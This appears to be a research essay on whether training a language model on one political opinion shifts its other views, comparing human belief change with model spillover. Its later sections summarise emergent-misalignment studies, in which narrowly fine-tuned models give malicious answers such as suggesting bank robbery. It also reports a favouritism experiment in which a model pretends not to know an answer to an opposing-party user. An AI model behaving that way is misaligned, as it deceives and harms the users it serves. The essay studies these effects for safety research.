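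The experiment probably does not show this. The abstract gives no result on gay rights. In Chipman (2016), *Fighting Transphobia in 10 Minutes*, an interview from Stanford's business school, Broockman says the attitudes under study concerned transgender people, "not toward gay people and marriage equality". He was contrasting his topic with that of a retracted study, so he may not have had every survey question in mind. But even a clear effect on gay rights would be hard to interpret. The canvassers got voters to talk about times when they had faced discrimination, and such memories bear directly on how voters see gay people too, so voters could have changed both opinions without inferring one from the other.

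### Naming the link and pointing out the clash

People may fail to update linked opinions simply because the link doesn't occur to them. Keskintürk (2025), in *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies*, expressed this idea as a choice. Let ρᵢ be a belief that has just changed and ρⱼ a related one, both between 0 and 1. Leaving them apart costs the person λ(ρᵢ − ρⱼ)², where λ measures how much the mismatch bothers them. Searching one's other beliefs and correcting the mismatch costs ck, where k is the effort involved and c falls below 1 when something in the surroundings points to the link. The person corrects the mismatch only if

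λ(ρᵢ − ρⱼ)² > ck.

If λ is 1, both beliefs start at 0.4 and an article raises the first to 0.7, the mismatch penalty is 0.09. The person leaves the other belief alone if a search takes 0.15 in effort, but a cue that halves the effort to 0.075 makes correcting it worthwhile.

Keskintürk tested the prediction on 2,414 Americans in five groups. Two groups saw information about income inequality, two saw information about social mobility, and one was a control. For each subject, one of the two groups also read a sentence suggesting that the two subjects were linked. For example, one group that saw the inequality graph also read that some experts suggest inequality "may be linked to differences in social mobility". The information changed beliefs about its own subject with or without the sentence. Beliefs about the other subject didn't detectably change in any group. In the groups that read the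 sentence, the estimated effects on the other subject were in the expected direction but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

Keskintürk concludes that making a link explicit isn't enough, but the cue may be too mild to support that conclusion. The sentence about inequality mentions a link but not its direction, so a reader could accept it without knowing whether to expect more mobility or less. The formula also treats two beliefs as consistent only if they are equal, which probability theory doesn't require. A coherent person can be nearly certain that inequality has risen but undecided about mobility.

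Coppock and Green tested the blunter method of pointing out apparent inconsistencies in people's views. They asked people whether they preferred smaller government with fewer services or larger government with more, and then whether to raise or cut federal spending on education. Between a quarter and a third gave answers that seemed to clash. The researchers told a random half of them about the clash and then asked everyone about five other areas of spending, including defence and foreign aid. On a scale from −1 (cut all five) to +1 (increase all five), pointing out the clash lowered the average among supporters of smaller government by 0.17 in one survey and 0.15 in the other. It seemed to raise the average among supporters of larger government, but there were too few of them to be sure.

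This suggests an answer to the puzzle about elites. Party leaders, interest groups and commentators often and loudly criticise politicians who depart from their side's positions, but hardly anyone does this to ordinary voters. Elite opinions could therefore become consistent across issues because other people correct them, without politicians inferring much from one issue to the next. It is less clear that this correction makes people more coherent. Someone can consistently want a smaller government and more money for schools if they would cut more elsewhere. Some respondents may have given up a reasonable exception because they were told in a survey that it was inconsistent.

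### Too little coherence, or separate reasons?

One explanation for why people's other opinions change so little is that people are less coherent than they should be. The Americans who wanted both more services and lower taxes are evidence for this, and so is an experiment by the psychologist William McGuire, which Converse describes. McGuire scattered the premises and conclusions of a few logical arguments through a long questionnaire for students. Nobody told the students about the connections, but when they answered the same questions a week later, their answers were less inconsistent. Thinking about the statements had apparently been enough for them to notice some of the conflicts. *Using a cognitive network model of moral and social beliefs to explain belief change* finds that people reduced the dissonance among their beliefs about genetically modified food or childhood vaccines when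 they focused on those beliefs, and that the dissonance increased again once their attention faded.

The other explanation is that people hold different opinions for different reasons, so a change in one often gives no reason to change another. An argument about how Wall Street helps companies raise money doesn't involve waiting lists for veterans. In an invented example, the article raises a reader's credence in lighter financial regulation from 0.40 to 0.60. Her credence in private insurance for veterans is 0.45 if lighter regulation is right and 0.35 if it isn't. If those conditional credences stay fixed, her credence in private insurance for veterans should rise by 0.20 × 0.10, or 0.02, which is a tenth of the original shift. A much weaker link between the two opinions would also be easy to defend. A survey could miss such a small shift even if every reader were perfectly coherent.

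An average can also stay the same when people update in opposite directions. For example, half of the people newly persuaded of a $17 minimum wage might rightly come to favor the tax credit more, while the other half rightly come to favor it less. This is a less likely explanation for the op-ed results, because Coppock and Green scored every question by agreement with the libertarian position, and distrust of government would push all the answers in the same direction.

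Separate reasons seem to me the better explanation for the four op-eds, and inattention the better one for taxes and services.

The link between inequality and fairness lies somewhere in between. To decide such cases, a researcher would have to ask people beforehand how they connect the two views. In a task that comes close, Brandt asks people to imagine supporting higher taxes, for example, and to rate how likely they would then be to support abortion rights. Brandt accepts that the ratings may still reflect which views people have seen go together, rather than a reason for linking them.

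Confinement is therefore often reasonable in people, at least between issues as far apart as wages and guns. People are a poorer guide to how a model should treat tax credits after its opinion on wages changes. A voter may keep her opinion on the credit because she never thinks about it, but an aide who wants help with a low-pay package needs a model that takes it into account.

### Why a language model moves the whole bundle

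Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on right-leaning economics answers moved its opinions in ten other categories 87% as far, on average, as its opinions on economics. The corresponding figure for the people who read op-eds was 1.4%. The two figures come from different scales and questions, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain so large a gap. Correlated opinions change separately in people but tend to move together when a model is trained.

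One likely reason is that the correlations mostly show where society is divided, not how opinions are connected in one person's mind. Brandt drew this conclusion after finding that correlations from a single survey were very similar to those between people's average positions over ten years. A language model learns from text by people on both sides of these divisions. That text contains a great deal of evidence about which opinions occur together, but probably much less about what happens to a person's other opinions when they change their mind about one issue. If training on one opinion makes the model write more like people on one side, static constraint among the people who wrote the text becomes dynamic constraint in the model. This fits the persona explanation from Marks and colleagues, but no experiment has tested it by comparing people and models directly.

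When people learn who supports a policy, they can also connect it to many other issues. Brandt told some participants that Democrats or Republicans liked a farm-subsidy policy they knew little about. These participants then saw the policy as connected with their party and with almost every other issue in the study. The experiment shows a change in perceived connections, not in opinions on those other issues. Even so, 200 answers in a consistent political voice may resemble a party label more than an argument about one policy.

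The comparison has limits. An op-ed gives a reader reasons about one issue, while fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses for many. The reader sees the op-ed once and can reject it, but training repeats its examples and adjusts the model until it reproduces them, whether or not they contain a good argument. The human results are also averages over thousands of people, whereas a fine-tuned model is a single system. Finally, the experiments don't show how people's opinions would change after years in a new party or profession, which might be more like training.

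Text in a prompt is more like an op-ed, because it leaves the weights unchanged. Here the gap between people and models depends on the direction of the text. When Graham and colleagues put right-leaning economics answers in GPT-4.1's prompt, its other opinions moved only about 5% as far as its economic ones, which is within the range for people. With left-leaning answers, they moved about two-thirds as far. But the prompt also asked for the same perspective on every topic, and the op-ed readers were given no such instruction.

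## Whether a model's political views are coherent before editing

A defender of confinement could argue that it can't damage coherence the model never had. If a model supports a $17 minimum wage in one conversation and opposes it in the next, freezing its view on tax credits doesn't make its views less coherent. Whether this argument holds depends on how coherent models' political answers are before editing, and on whether it makes sense to demand coherence of a language model at all.

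### When coherence norms apply

In *Are language models rational?*, the philosopher Thomas Hofweber and three computer scientists ask which models ought to be coherent. Coherence norms require a system's beliefs at any one time to be free of contradictions and its degrees of belief to follow the rules of probability. These norms apply to people, who are irrational when they break them, but not to a toaster, which is arational.

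Hofweber and colleagues argue that coherence norms apply to a system only if its internal states aim at truth. A false belief is defective, but falsely imagining that one is the head chef of a French restaurant is not. During initial training, a model's internal states only have to help it predict text, and an accurate picture of the world counts as a success only because it improves the predictions. The text also contradicts itself, so a model that learnt it well might do the same. A model with no further training therefore generally has no beliefs and is arational. If human raters then reward it for truthful answers, its internal states are also supposed to be true, and the norms begin to apply.

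The philosopher James Joyce defended probabilistic norms with an argument about accuracy. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in a job forecast and 0.6 in its negation. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the credences and the truth values, which are 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, so a lower score is better. The model scores 0.45 if the forecast is right and 0.65 if it is wrong. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 would score 0.405 and 0.605, which is more accurate in both cases. Joyce showed that for every incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is more accurate whichever claims turn out to be true.

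The argument applies most clearly to the factual premises behind a political opinion. Raters can reward a model for a true answer about job losses, but many developers want the model to present both sides when asked what Congress should do.

### Reading credences from token probabilities

To test for coherence, an evaluator needs a way to measure credences. Hofweber and colleagues ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the replies that assent, such as "yes" and "sure". They do the same for replies that dissent, and define

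credence in p = assent ÷ (assent + dissent).

The calculation leaves out replies that say neither "yes" nor "no", so the model in the minimum-wage example could have a credence of 0.2 while giving even-handed answers. If it would say "yes" 1% of the time, "no" 4% of the time and something noncommittal otherwise, its credence is 0.01 ÷ 0.05, or 0.2. But this figure depends on replies that the model rarely gives. If "yes" rose from 1% to 2% and "no" stayed at 4%, the credence would rise to 0.33.

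The evaluator measures a model's credences in p and in not-p with separate questions. These credences can add up to more or less than 1, so the formula doesn't make a model coherent by definition. The evaluator measures only the beliefs that show in a model's answers, so it would fail for a model that had learnt to lie.

Even a clear contradiction is hard to interpret, because the model may be incoherent or may have accurately learned text that contradicts itself. To tell these cases apart, Hofweber and colleagues propose training models from scratch on text with a known amount of contradiction.

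### Many speakers in one model

Others deny that a model has a single set of beliefs to test. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a language model as a simulator that can play any number of characters. It keeps open all the characters that fit the text so far, rather than settling on one at the start of a conversation. They compare this to a game of 20 questions in which a chatbot is supposed to have thought of an object but hasn't chosen one. It only gives answers that fit its earlier ones, so if the user regenerates the last reply, it may name a different object that fits equally well. On this view, a model has no single opinion on the minimum wage, because the characters it can play may hold different ones.

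Language models can express a wide range of political views when asked to play different people. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had seven open models take the Political Compass Test in the roles of 200,000 invented people. The test uses 62 statements to place people on an economic and a social scale. Llama-3.1-70B's answers covered 49% of the compass, compared with 35% for the 8-billion-parameter version.

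A model with many speakers can still have coherent credences, because an average of coherent credences is also coherent. Suppose half the speakers give 0.9 to the $17 minimum wage and 0.1 to its negation, and the other half do the reverse. The model's averages are both 0.5, so they add up to 1, even though individual conversations contradict one another. The credences become incoherent when a question's wording affects which speakers answer it. If supporters give 80% of the answers to a question about "a living wage" but 30% of the answers to one about "a government wage mandate", the model's credence in the same policy is 0.74 under the first wording and 0.34 under the second.

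The many-speakers view doesn't rule out testing one speaker. Shanahan and colleagues focus on models before fine-tuning, but acknowledge that companies use fine-tuning and prompts to give chatbots a friendly, helpful character. They also accept that a simulated character can appear to have beliefs, though they deny that the simulator has any. A character's apparent beliefs can be coherent or incoherent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) suggests giving a model one role for each batch of questions and testing coherence only within that role, since it isn't clear that different roles should agree.

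This is enough for confinement to matter, because the legislative aide consults only one character, the Assistant. If the Assistant's advice on wages doesn't fit its advice on tax credits, it doesn't help the aide that another character would have noticed the mismatch.

### How far wording moves the answers

How steady that character is depends partly on how the question is worded. An early study, *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024), found models fairly consistent. It compared their answers to 8,000 questions across paraphrases, related questions on the same topic, answer formats and translations. The study's score is 0 if the answers don't vary and about 0.46 if a model switches completely between support and opposition. For related questions on controversial American topics, people averaged 0.29 and the 70-billion-parameter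 Llama 3 chat model averaged 0.19. The model scored 0 on women's rights but about 0.4 on euthanasia.

The same model before its chat training was even steadier, at 0.12. This doesn't necessarily count against the many-speakers view, because a model can score well either by having settled views or by having none. A model that gave even odds of support and opposition on every question would get a perfect score, since its answers would never vary.

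*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested how politically loaded wording affects ten models' answers on ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Its paired questions differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Swapping the terms reversed the side the model took in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed ones. Reversals were more common in multiple-choice answers (24.0% and 7.3%) than in free text (9.8% and 1.2%).

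The figure for closed models is low overall, but the models differ widely. In multiple-choice answers, GPT-6 Luna reversed in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reversed in at most 0.9%. The free-text figure for open-weight models ranges from 7.8% to 20.5%, depending on which model judges the answers.

On average, the answers moved towards the political side whose terms the question used. They also moved towards the user's politics when the prompt stated them. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues call this ideological mimicry. One would expect it if the wording helps determine which speaker the model imitates, though their experiment doesn't identify the cause.

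A model can reverse its answer without being incoherent. "Illegal immigrants" emphasizes a broken law and "undocumented migrants" emphasizes missing papers, and the researchers accept that such terms aren't strict synonyms. Answers also vary by chance. With identical wording, one model's multiple-choice answers contradicted each other between runs in 10.9% of the terminology cases, although the other nine models were more consistent.

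The shifts are large enough to matter for studies of spillover. Swapping the terms moved the open-weight models' answers by an average of 0.88 points on a five-point scale, or 22% of its length. Training GPT-4.1 on right-leaning economics answers moved its other opinions by about 20% of the scale that Graham and colleagues used. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differ, but an evaluator who asked about "gun safety laws" before training and "gun control" afterwards could easily mistake the effect of the wording for spillover.

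Even instructions without a political slant can affect a model's answers. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) gave the test to four small open models with ten different sets of instructions, and the choice of instructions affected all four models' economic scores. Larger models aren't reliably more stable. In the experiments by Bernardelle and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B had a stability score of 0.93 out of 1 when the answer options changed order, but only 0.68 when the prompt was paraphrased, below the 0.73 of the 8-billion-parameter version.

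### Stances under argument

A model that keeps its stance when a statement is reworded may still change it when given an argument. Kabir and colleagues tested this with PReSS, on 12 models and 19 economic statements from the Political Compass Test. Each model responded to each statement alone, then with an argument for it, then with an argument for its negation. A stance counted as stable if it was the same all three times. The table gives the share of each kind of stance.

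| Stance | Left-leaning models | Right-leaning models |
|---|---|---|
| Stable left | 37.5% | 13.2% |
| Unstable left | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Stable right | 10.5% | 44.7% |
| Unstable right | 17.1% | 21.1% |

About half of the left-leaning models' stances were unstable, and more than a quarter were right-wing. The right-leaning models, which the researchers produced by fine-tuning left-leaning ones, still took the left-wing side about a third of the time. Stability also varied by topic within a single model. Qwen2.5-3B kept the same stance on about a quarter of the statements and often reversed its stance on many of the others.

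An unstable stance isn't necessarily incoherent, since reasonable people sometimes change their minds when they hear a good argument. But PReSS would give the same label to a model persuaded by a counter-argument and a model that agrees with whatever it reads. Each counter-argument begins by negating the statement, so the second model would endorse both the statement and its negation, which is incoherent.

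### Three properties that "consistency" can mean

Researchers use "consistency" for at least three properties of a model's answers: whether they stay the same when a question is reworded, whether answers to linked questions agree with each other, and whether they fit one ideological label. Only agreement between linked answers is belief coherence in the full sense. Giving the same answer to a reworded question is part of coherence, because two sentences with exactly the same meaning should get the same credence, but fitting an ideological label is not.

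Suppose a model gives a credence of 0.9 to "The best federal minimum wage would be $17" and 0.8 to "The best federal minimum wage would be $25". These credences are incoherent because they add up to 1.7, and at most one of the statements can be right, so the total can't coherently exceed 1. Suppose the model also gives the same credences however the statements are worded, and favours stricter gun laws and higher taxes on wealth. A left-right score would count all these answers as left-wing, and the model would look like a perfectly consistent progressive.

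A model that favours a $17 minimum wage and opposes stricter gun laws fits neither American party well, but its views don't conflict. Ideological fit, like static constraint in people, only shows which views occur together. Answers to related questions on one topic can also seem inconsistent when they aren't. As Moore and colleagues point out, someone can oppose euthanasia morally without wanting the law to forbid it, so a model that answers the two questions differently may still be coherent.

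Most direct tests of whether a model's related answers are consistent are not about politics, and models do poorly on them. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4's probabilities for logically related events systematically broke the rules of probability, much as people's do. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models to forecast stock returns and calculated the largest profit that someone betting against those forecasts could guarantee. The forecasts were substantially incoherent, and more so when the events had richer logical links. Irrelevant details in the prompt could make the incoherence about ten times worse.

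The objection that the model was never coherent is therefore partly right. A model is unlikely to start out fully coherent, and an evaluator who finds a conflict after confinement can't assume that confinement caused it. But a model that is slightly incoherent before training can be much more incoherent afterwards.

### What to measure before training

To detect such a change, an evaluator has to measure all three properties before and after training. To measure steadiness, the evaluator would ask each question several times and in several wordings, including the terms that each side prefers. To measure agreement between linked answers, they would give the model a fixed role and ask the same questions used to measure legitimate updating, including the conditional ones. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025) adds a quick check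 that doesn't require knowing the correct answer, which is whether the model ever rates a specific claim as more probable than the general claim it falls under. A left-right score can record ideological fit, but it shouldn't be treated as evidence of coherence.

The study also needs a control model, trained for the same time on text with no political content, because fine-tuning on neutral text can also change a model's answers. Kamal and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on eight datasets, four political and four neutral, and this changed between 27% and 60% of the answers, depending on the model. These figures include changes of strength, such as from "strongly agree" to "agree". The political datasets did not reliably change more answers than the neutral ones. For Llama3-8B, political news articles changed 44% of answers and film reviews 37%, but neutral conversations changed 51%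 and political conversations 42%.

The tax-credit example, with invented figures, shows how the comparison would work. As before, A is the view that Congress should raise the minimum wage to $17, and B is the view that it should expand the tax credit. The law of total probability gives the credence in B implied by the model's other answers. The gap is the difference between this implied credence and the model's stated credence in B.

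| Model | A | B if A is right | B if A is wrong | B implied | B stated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Neutral control | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Confined, link unchanged | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Confined, link weakened | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.02 |

If the link between the two policies stays the same, confinement raises the gap from 0.06 to 0.29. Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for about 0.03 of that rise, so the evaluator could fairly say confinement damaged the model's coherence. If the link weakens, the gap almost disappears and the model is more coherent than at the start. But its views on the minimum wage and the tax credit are now much less connected, so the evaluator should report the conditional credences as well as the gap.

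Neither result would mean much without the wording tests. If paraphrasing the question about tax credits can raise or lower the stated credence by 0.2, a gap of 0.29 after training is only weak evidence of damage.

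## What a confined opinion would show about character

Developers want to give models values that apply only in some situations. A hospital might want a model to be unusually cautious about drug doses but no more cautious than before about recipes and spreadsheets. If training can't change one opinion by itself, teaching a model a narrow value may also change its character, meaning the general dispositions it shows across many topics. The hospital's model might start to hedge every answer or refuse harmless requests. A confined political opinion would be some evidence that developers can avoid such side effects, but the strength of that evidence would depend on what kept the opinion confined.

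### Bad code and bad advice

The best-known evidence that narrow training can change character is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that surveyed experts failed to predict this.

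Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions and trained separate copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They then asked each copy 44 unrelated questions and counted the answers that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong answers in any of the subjects made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model trained on bad car maintenance advice was asked for ten ways to make money quickly, and its first suggestion was to rob a bank.

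The change is only partial. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, trained four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. They then asked each trained model eight open-ended questions 30 times. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned, compared with at most 0.42% after training on good advice in the same fields.

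These experiments show that narrow training can change a model's character, but they may exaggerate the risk that training on a political opinion would do so. If a model infers what kind of speaker would give its training answers, bad advice about brakes suggests someone careless or malicious, while an argument against the death penalty does not, because all kinds of people make such arguments.

### Directions behind the change

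Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features, each a direction in activation space. Of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 that had become most active after training on wrong answers. They then tested these by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations to strengthen it or subtracting it to weaken it.

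Ten features controlled misalignment best, and the strongest responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better. Weakening it removed nearly all the misalignment in the copy trained on insecure code, but less in the one trained on bad legal advice.

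Vetter and colleagues found similar features in all four of their models. Strengthening one feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of the model's answers misaligned, more than any of their fine-tuning did. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect. Emergent misalignment also weakens some features, and OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that strengthening some of these again can realign the model.

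Persona vectors are a simpler way to find such directions. Researchers run a model once with a prompt that tells it to be evil and once with a prompt that tells it to be kind, then take the difference between its activations, as *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes. The 2025 work that introduced persona vectors found that narrow fine-tuning shifts models broadly along these directions.

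If one direction controls a model's behaviour on many subjects, a developer can hardly use it to change behaviour on only one. But Li and colleagues doubt that there is a single direction for misalignment. They compared the directions that different training sets produce, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In one model, the score was 0.77 for bad medical advice and bad financial advice, but −0.04 for bad medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made that model more misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds that earlier evidence for a shared direction came from fine-tuned versions of one released model, so their agreement is less surprising.

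Li and colleagues also found that misalignment fades as prompts get further from the training data. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how much a model's activations on 822 test prompts differed from its activations on the training prompts. The more the activations differed, the less evil the model's answers were after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. That figure is for averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so single answers are much harder to predict. When the researchers instead prompted a model to adopt an evil persona, distance made no difference. Emergent misalignment therefore doesn't look like a complete switch from one character to another, and a developer may be able to predict which answers a narrow change will affect.

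### Favouritism over fruit

Another experiment tested whether a narrow habit of favouritism would become a general one. The researchers gave the open model Qwen3-14B a favourite fruit in its prompt and trained it to agree with users who shared the preference and contradict users who didn't. They then asked it philosophy questions and replaced the fruit with film genres. The trained model was no more likely than the original to agree with users who shared its preference or to contradict those who didn't.

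In a second version, the researchers trained the model to help users who liked the same fruit and to hedge or refuse when users didn't. Sometimes this carried over to politics. In one example, the prompt described the model as a strong supporter of the Democratic Party and the user as a Republican, and the user asked for the smallest prime number ending in 5. The model considered the right answer, 5, and then said it didn't know. It did not withhold answers when the prompt only hinted that the user was a Republican. The researchers judged this version by reading examples, so the results are weak evidence of political favouritism.

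The most useful result for confinement came from a training set in which three-quarters of the examples showed disagreement. The training was meant to teach the model to treat like-minded users differently from others, but it instead weakened the model's general disposition to agree. Its rate of agreement fell from 83.5% to 69.0% with like-minded users and from 72.0% to 67.0% with the others.

### What developers say

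Anthropic and OpenAI both say that narrow training can affect a model's character. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models, says that training in quite narrow behaviour "often has broad effects" on the model's understanding of who Claude is. It gives the example of teaching Claude always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't serve the user. Claude might conclude that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself from blame than about the person it is talking to, and that trait could affect its behaviour in any context.

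OpenAI suggests a similar way to predict what training will do. A developer should ask what sort of person would excel at the training task, and how that person would behave in other situations.

Anthropic cites this risk as a reason to explain its rules to the model. *Claude's new constitution* says that giving reasons makes training more likely to cultivate good values. A developer could apply the same idea to an opinion by including a reason for it that doesn't extend to other topics. Neither document reports an experiment on this, and the word "often" allows for some narrow changes that stay narrow.

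### Forcing a change to stay narrow

Researchers have managed to confine the effects of even harmful training. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, they trained a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. When they mixed in good advice on other subjects, the model still became broadly misaligned with only a sixth of the data bad. With a smaller share of bad data, it didn't learn the medical behaviour well either.

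What worked was a penalty on any change outside medicine. The researchers minimised

loss on the medical answers + λ × KL divergence on other subjects.

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's, and λ sets how heavily training penalizes that movement. With a large λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the model became broadly misaligned.

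The broad change seems easier to learn. It fits the medical training answers better than the narrow one, with a smaller change to the weights, and random noise in the weights damages it less. One explanation, from a comment on the post, is that a narrowly misaligned model has to detect whether each question is medical before it gives bad advice, and the training loss penalizes rare mistakes heavily.

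Some invented figures show how large this effect could be. The loss on an answer is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives it. A model that gives bad advice on everything might assign each training answer a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.11. A narrow model might do the same on 95% of the questions but take the other 5% for non-medical and assign those answers 0.001, for a loss of 6.91. Its average loss is then

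0.95 × 0.11 + 0.05 × 6.91 = 0.45,

about four times as high, although it misjudged only one question in 20. The researchers had not yet tested this explanation.

### Three ways an opinion could stay confined

Suppose a developer trains a model to oppose the death penalty, and tests find no change in its other opinions. This could happen for three quite different reasons.

A confined opinion might be grounded, blocked, or recited. It is grounded if the model holds it for reasons that don't apply elsewhere. It is blocked if those reasons do apply elsewhere but something stops the opinion from affecting other answers, as a KL penalty or the frozen neurons of InhibitFT could. It is recited if the model produces the trained answer when the topic comes up and otherwise makes no use of it.

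Three requests can help distinguish the kinds of confinement. Suppose that before training, the model presented both sides of the death penalty debate, accepted life imprisonment without parole for the worst murders, and included execution among the penalties when a user in a state with capital punishment asked for a draft sentencing policy. The table shows what to expect from the model after training under each kind of confinement.

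| Request | Grounded | Blocked | Recited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain why you oppose the death penalty | A reason specific to execution, such as that courts can't undo one | A reason that reaches further, such as that anyone can reform | The arguments from the training answers |
| Is life imprisonment without parole acceptable? | Yes, because a court can still release someone who turns out to be innocent | Yes, although the reason it gave counts against this | Yes, with no connection to its view on execution |
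| Draft a sentencing policy for murder | Advises against execution and adds a way to review convictions | Includes execution as before, but can revise the draft to fit its view when asked | Includes execution as before, and can't revise much beyond that one penalty |

The first answer is rarely enough, because the developer's examples probably contain good reasons that a model can recite. A better test is a follow-up question that removes the reason. For example, an evaluator could ask the model to imagine courts that never convict an innocent person. If the model opposes the death penalty because of wrongful convictions, its opposition should weaken or it should offer a further reason. A model that is only reciting reasons would probably keep warning about wrongful convictions.

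The question about life imprisonment separates a grounded opinion from a blocked one only if the model's reason for its opinion also applies to life imprisonment. A spillover score would not distinguish the two, so the evaluator has to compare the answer with the reason. If the model gives as its reason that the state should never give up on anyone, but then accepts prison until death, it might still be able to defend both views, for instance on the grounds that a prisoner can reform without being released. If it can't offer such a defence, the opinion is more likely to be blocked.

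The drafting request is the hardest of the three because it never asks for an opinion. Training on stated opinions can affect practical tasks as well as answers, so a grounded opinion should show in the model's response. The model could advise against execution without overruling the user, and still draft the clause if the user wants it. The evaluator can also check for recitation by varying the wording. If a model opposes "the death penalty" but helps a governor schedule a lethal injection without comment, it has learnt little more than a response to a phrase.

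Another test is to remove whatever confined the opinion and train a little longer on the same answers. A grounded opinion should stay confined, while a blocked one should spread, as the bad medical advice did when the researchers removed the penalty. A recited opinion is harder to predict, since further training might replace the recitation with a broader change that fits the answers better.

Activations can provide a further check. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature sometimes predicted misalignment before it appeared in the answers they sampled. Likewise, a model's character could change in ways the test questions didn't bring out, even if the change of opinion looks confined.

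Only a grounded opinion would be a good model for installing a narrow value. A blocked opinion would show that a developer can suppress side effects, but later training for another purpose might remove the block. A recited opinion would show very little about values. It could also harm the model's character, because a user who asks why the model opposes the death penalty would hear reasons that don't affect its advice. Askell and colleagues distinguish sincere assertions from performative ones, which speaker and listener both know are not the speaker's own view. Honesty applies only to sincere assertions. If the developer openly says that an opinion was assigned, it could count as performative, but most users would take a recited opinion as sincere.

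### What one success leaves open

Even a grounded opinion on the death penalty might be a special case. Some conservatives oppose executions on religious grounds, some libertarians because they distrust the state, and many progressives because they think the courts are unfair. A model's training text therefore includes writing by people who share this view but disagree about much else. If spillover occurs because the model infers what the speaker is like, this opinion should be among the easiest to confine, and a view that only one political camp holds should be harder.

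Narrow values could be even harder to confine. Few people in the training text give dangerous medical advice on purpose but are otherwise kind and careful, which may be one reason why training a model to give bad medical advice so readily affects its other behavior. Confining a change to the model's opinion on the death penalty would show that some stances can be separated from the rest. To draw conclusions about values in general, a developer would need to succeed with several stances, including ones that usually occur together with others, and with at least one value that affects what the model does.

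### What a failure leaves open

If the model's views on abortion and policing also changed, the developer might conclude that its values form a single whole. But the training method could be responsible. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject and measured the same behaviour in others. The two rates followed a simple rule:

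Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained subject).

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 16% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The slope β measures how strongly the behaviour spreads. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the usual safeguards against overfitting hardly affected β. These changes reduced spillover mainly by making the model learn less of what it was supposed to.

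The slope did depend on which layers the researchers trained. When they trained models on unsafe medical advice and tested them on questions about home repairs, the slope was 0.63 if they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 if they trained only the last three. Suppose α is −1 in both cases and the model gives unsafe medical advice 84% of the time. It would then give unsafe advice on repairs about 36% of the time with the steeper slope, and still about 26% of the time with the shallower one.

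Other results also suggest that how far a change spreads depends on the training method. In *Objective Matters* (2026), training with a KL penalty produced almost no drift in traits such as narcissism, while ordinary fine-tuning produced more drift when the training set was large. The form of the examples also matters. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice without changing the content, emergent misalignment fell by about half on average. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 became more authoritarian on a political test after training on passages from an old essay about evolution, reworded in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. If training a model on one opinion changes others, the developer might only need to rewrite the training answers to prevent it.

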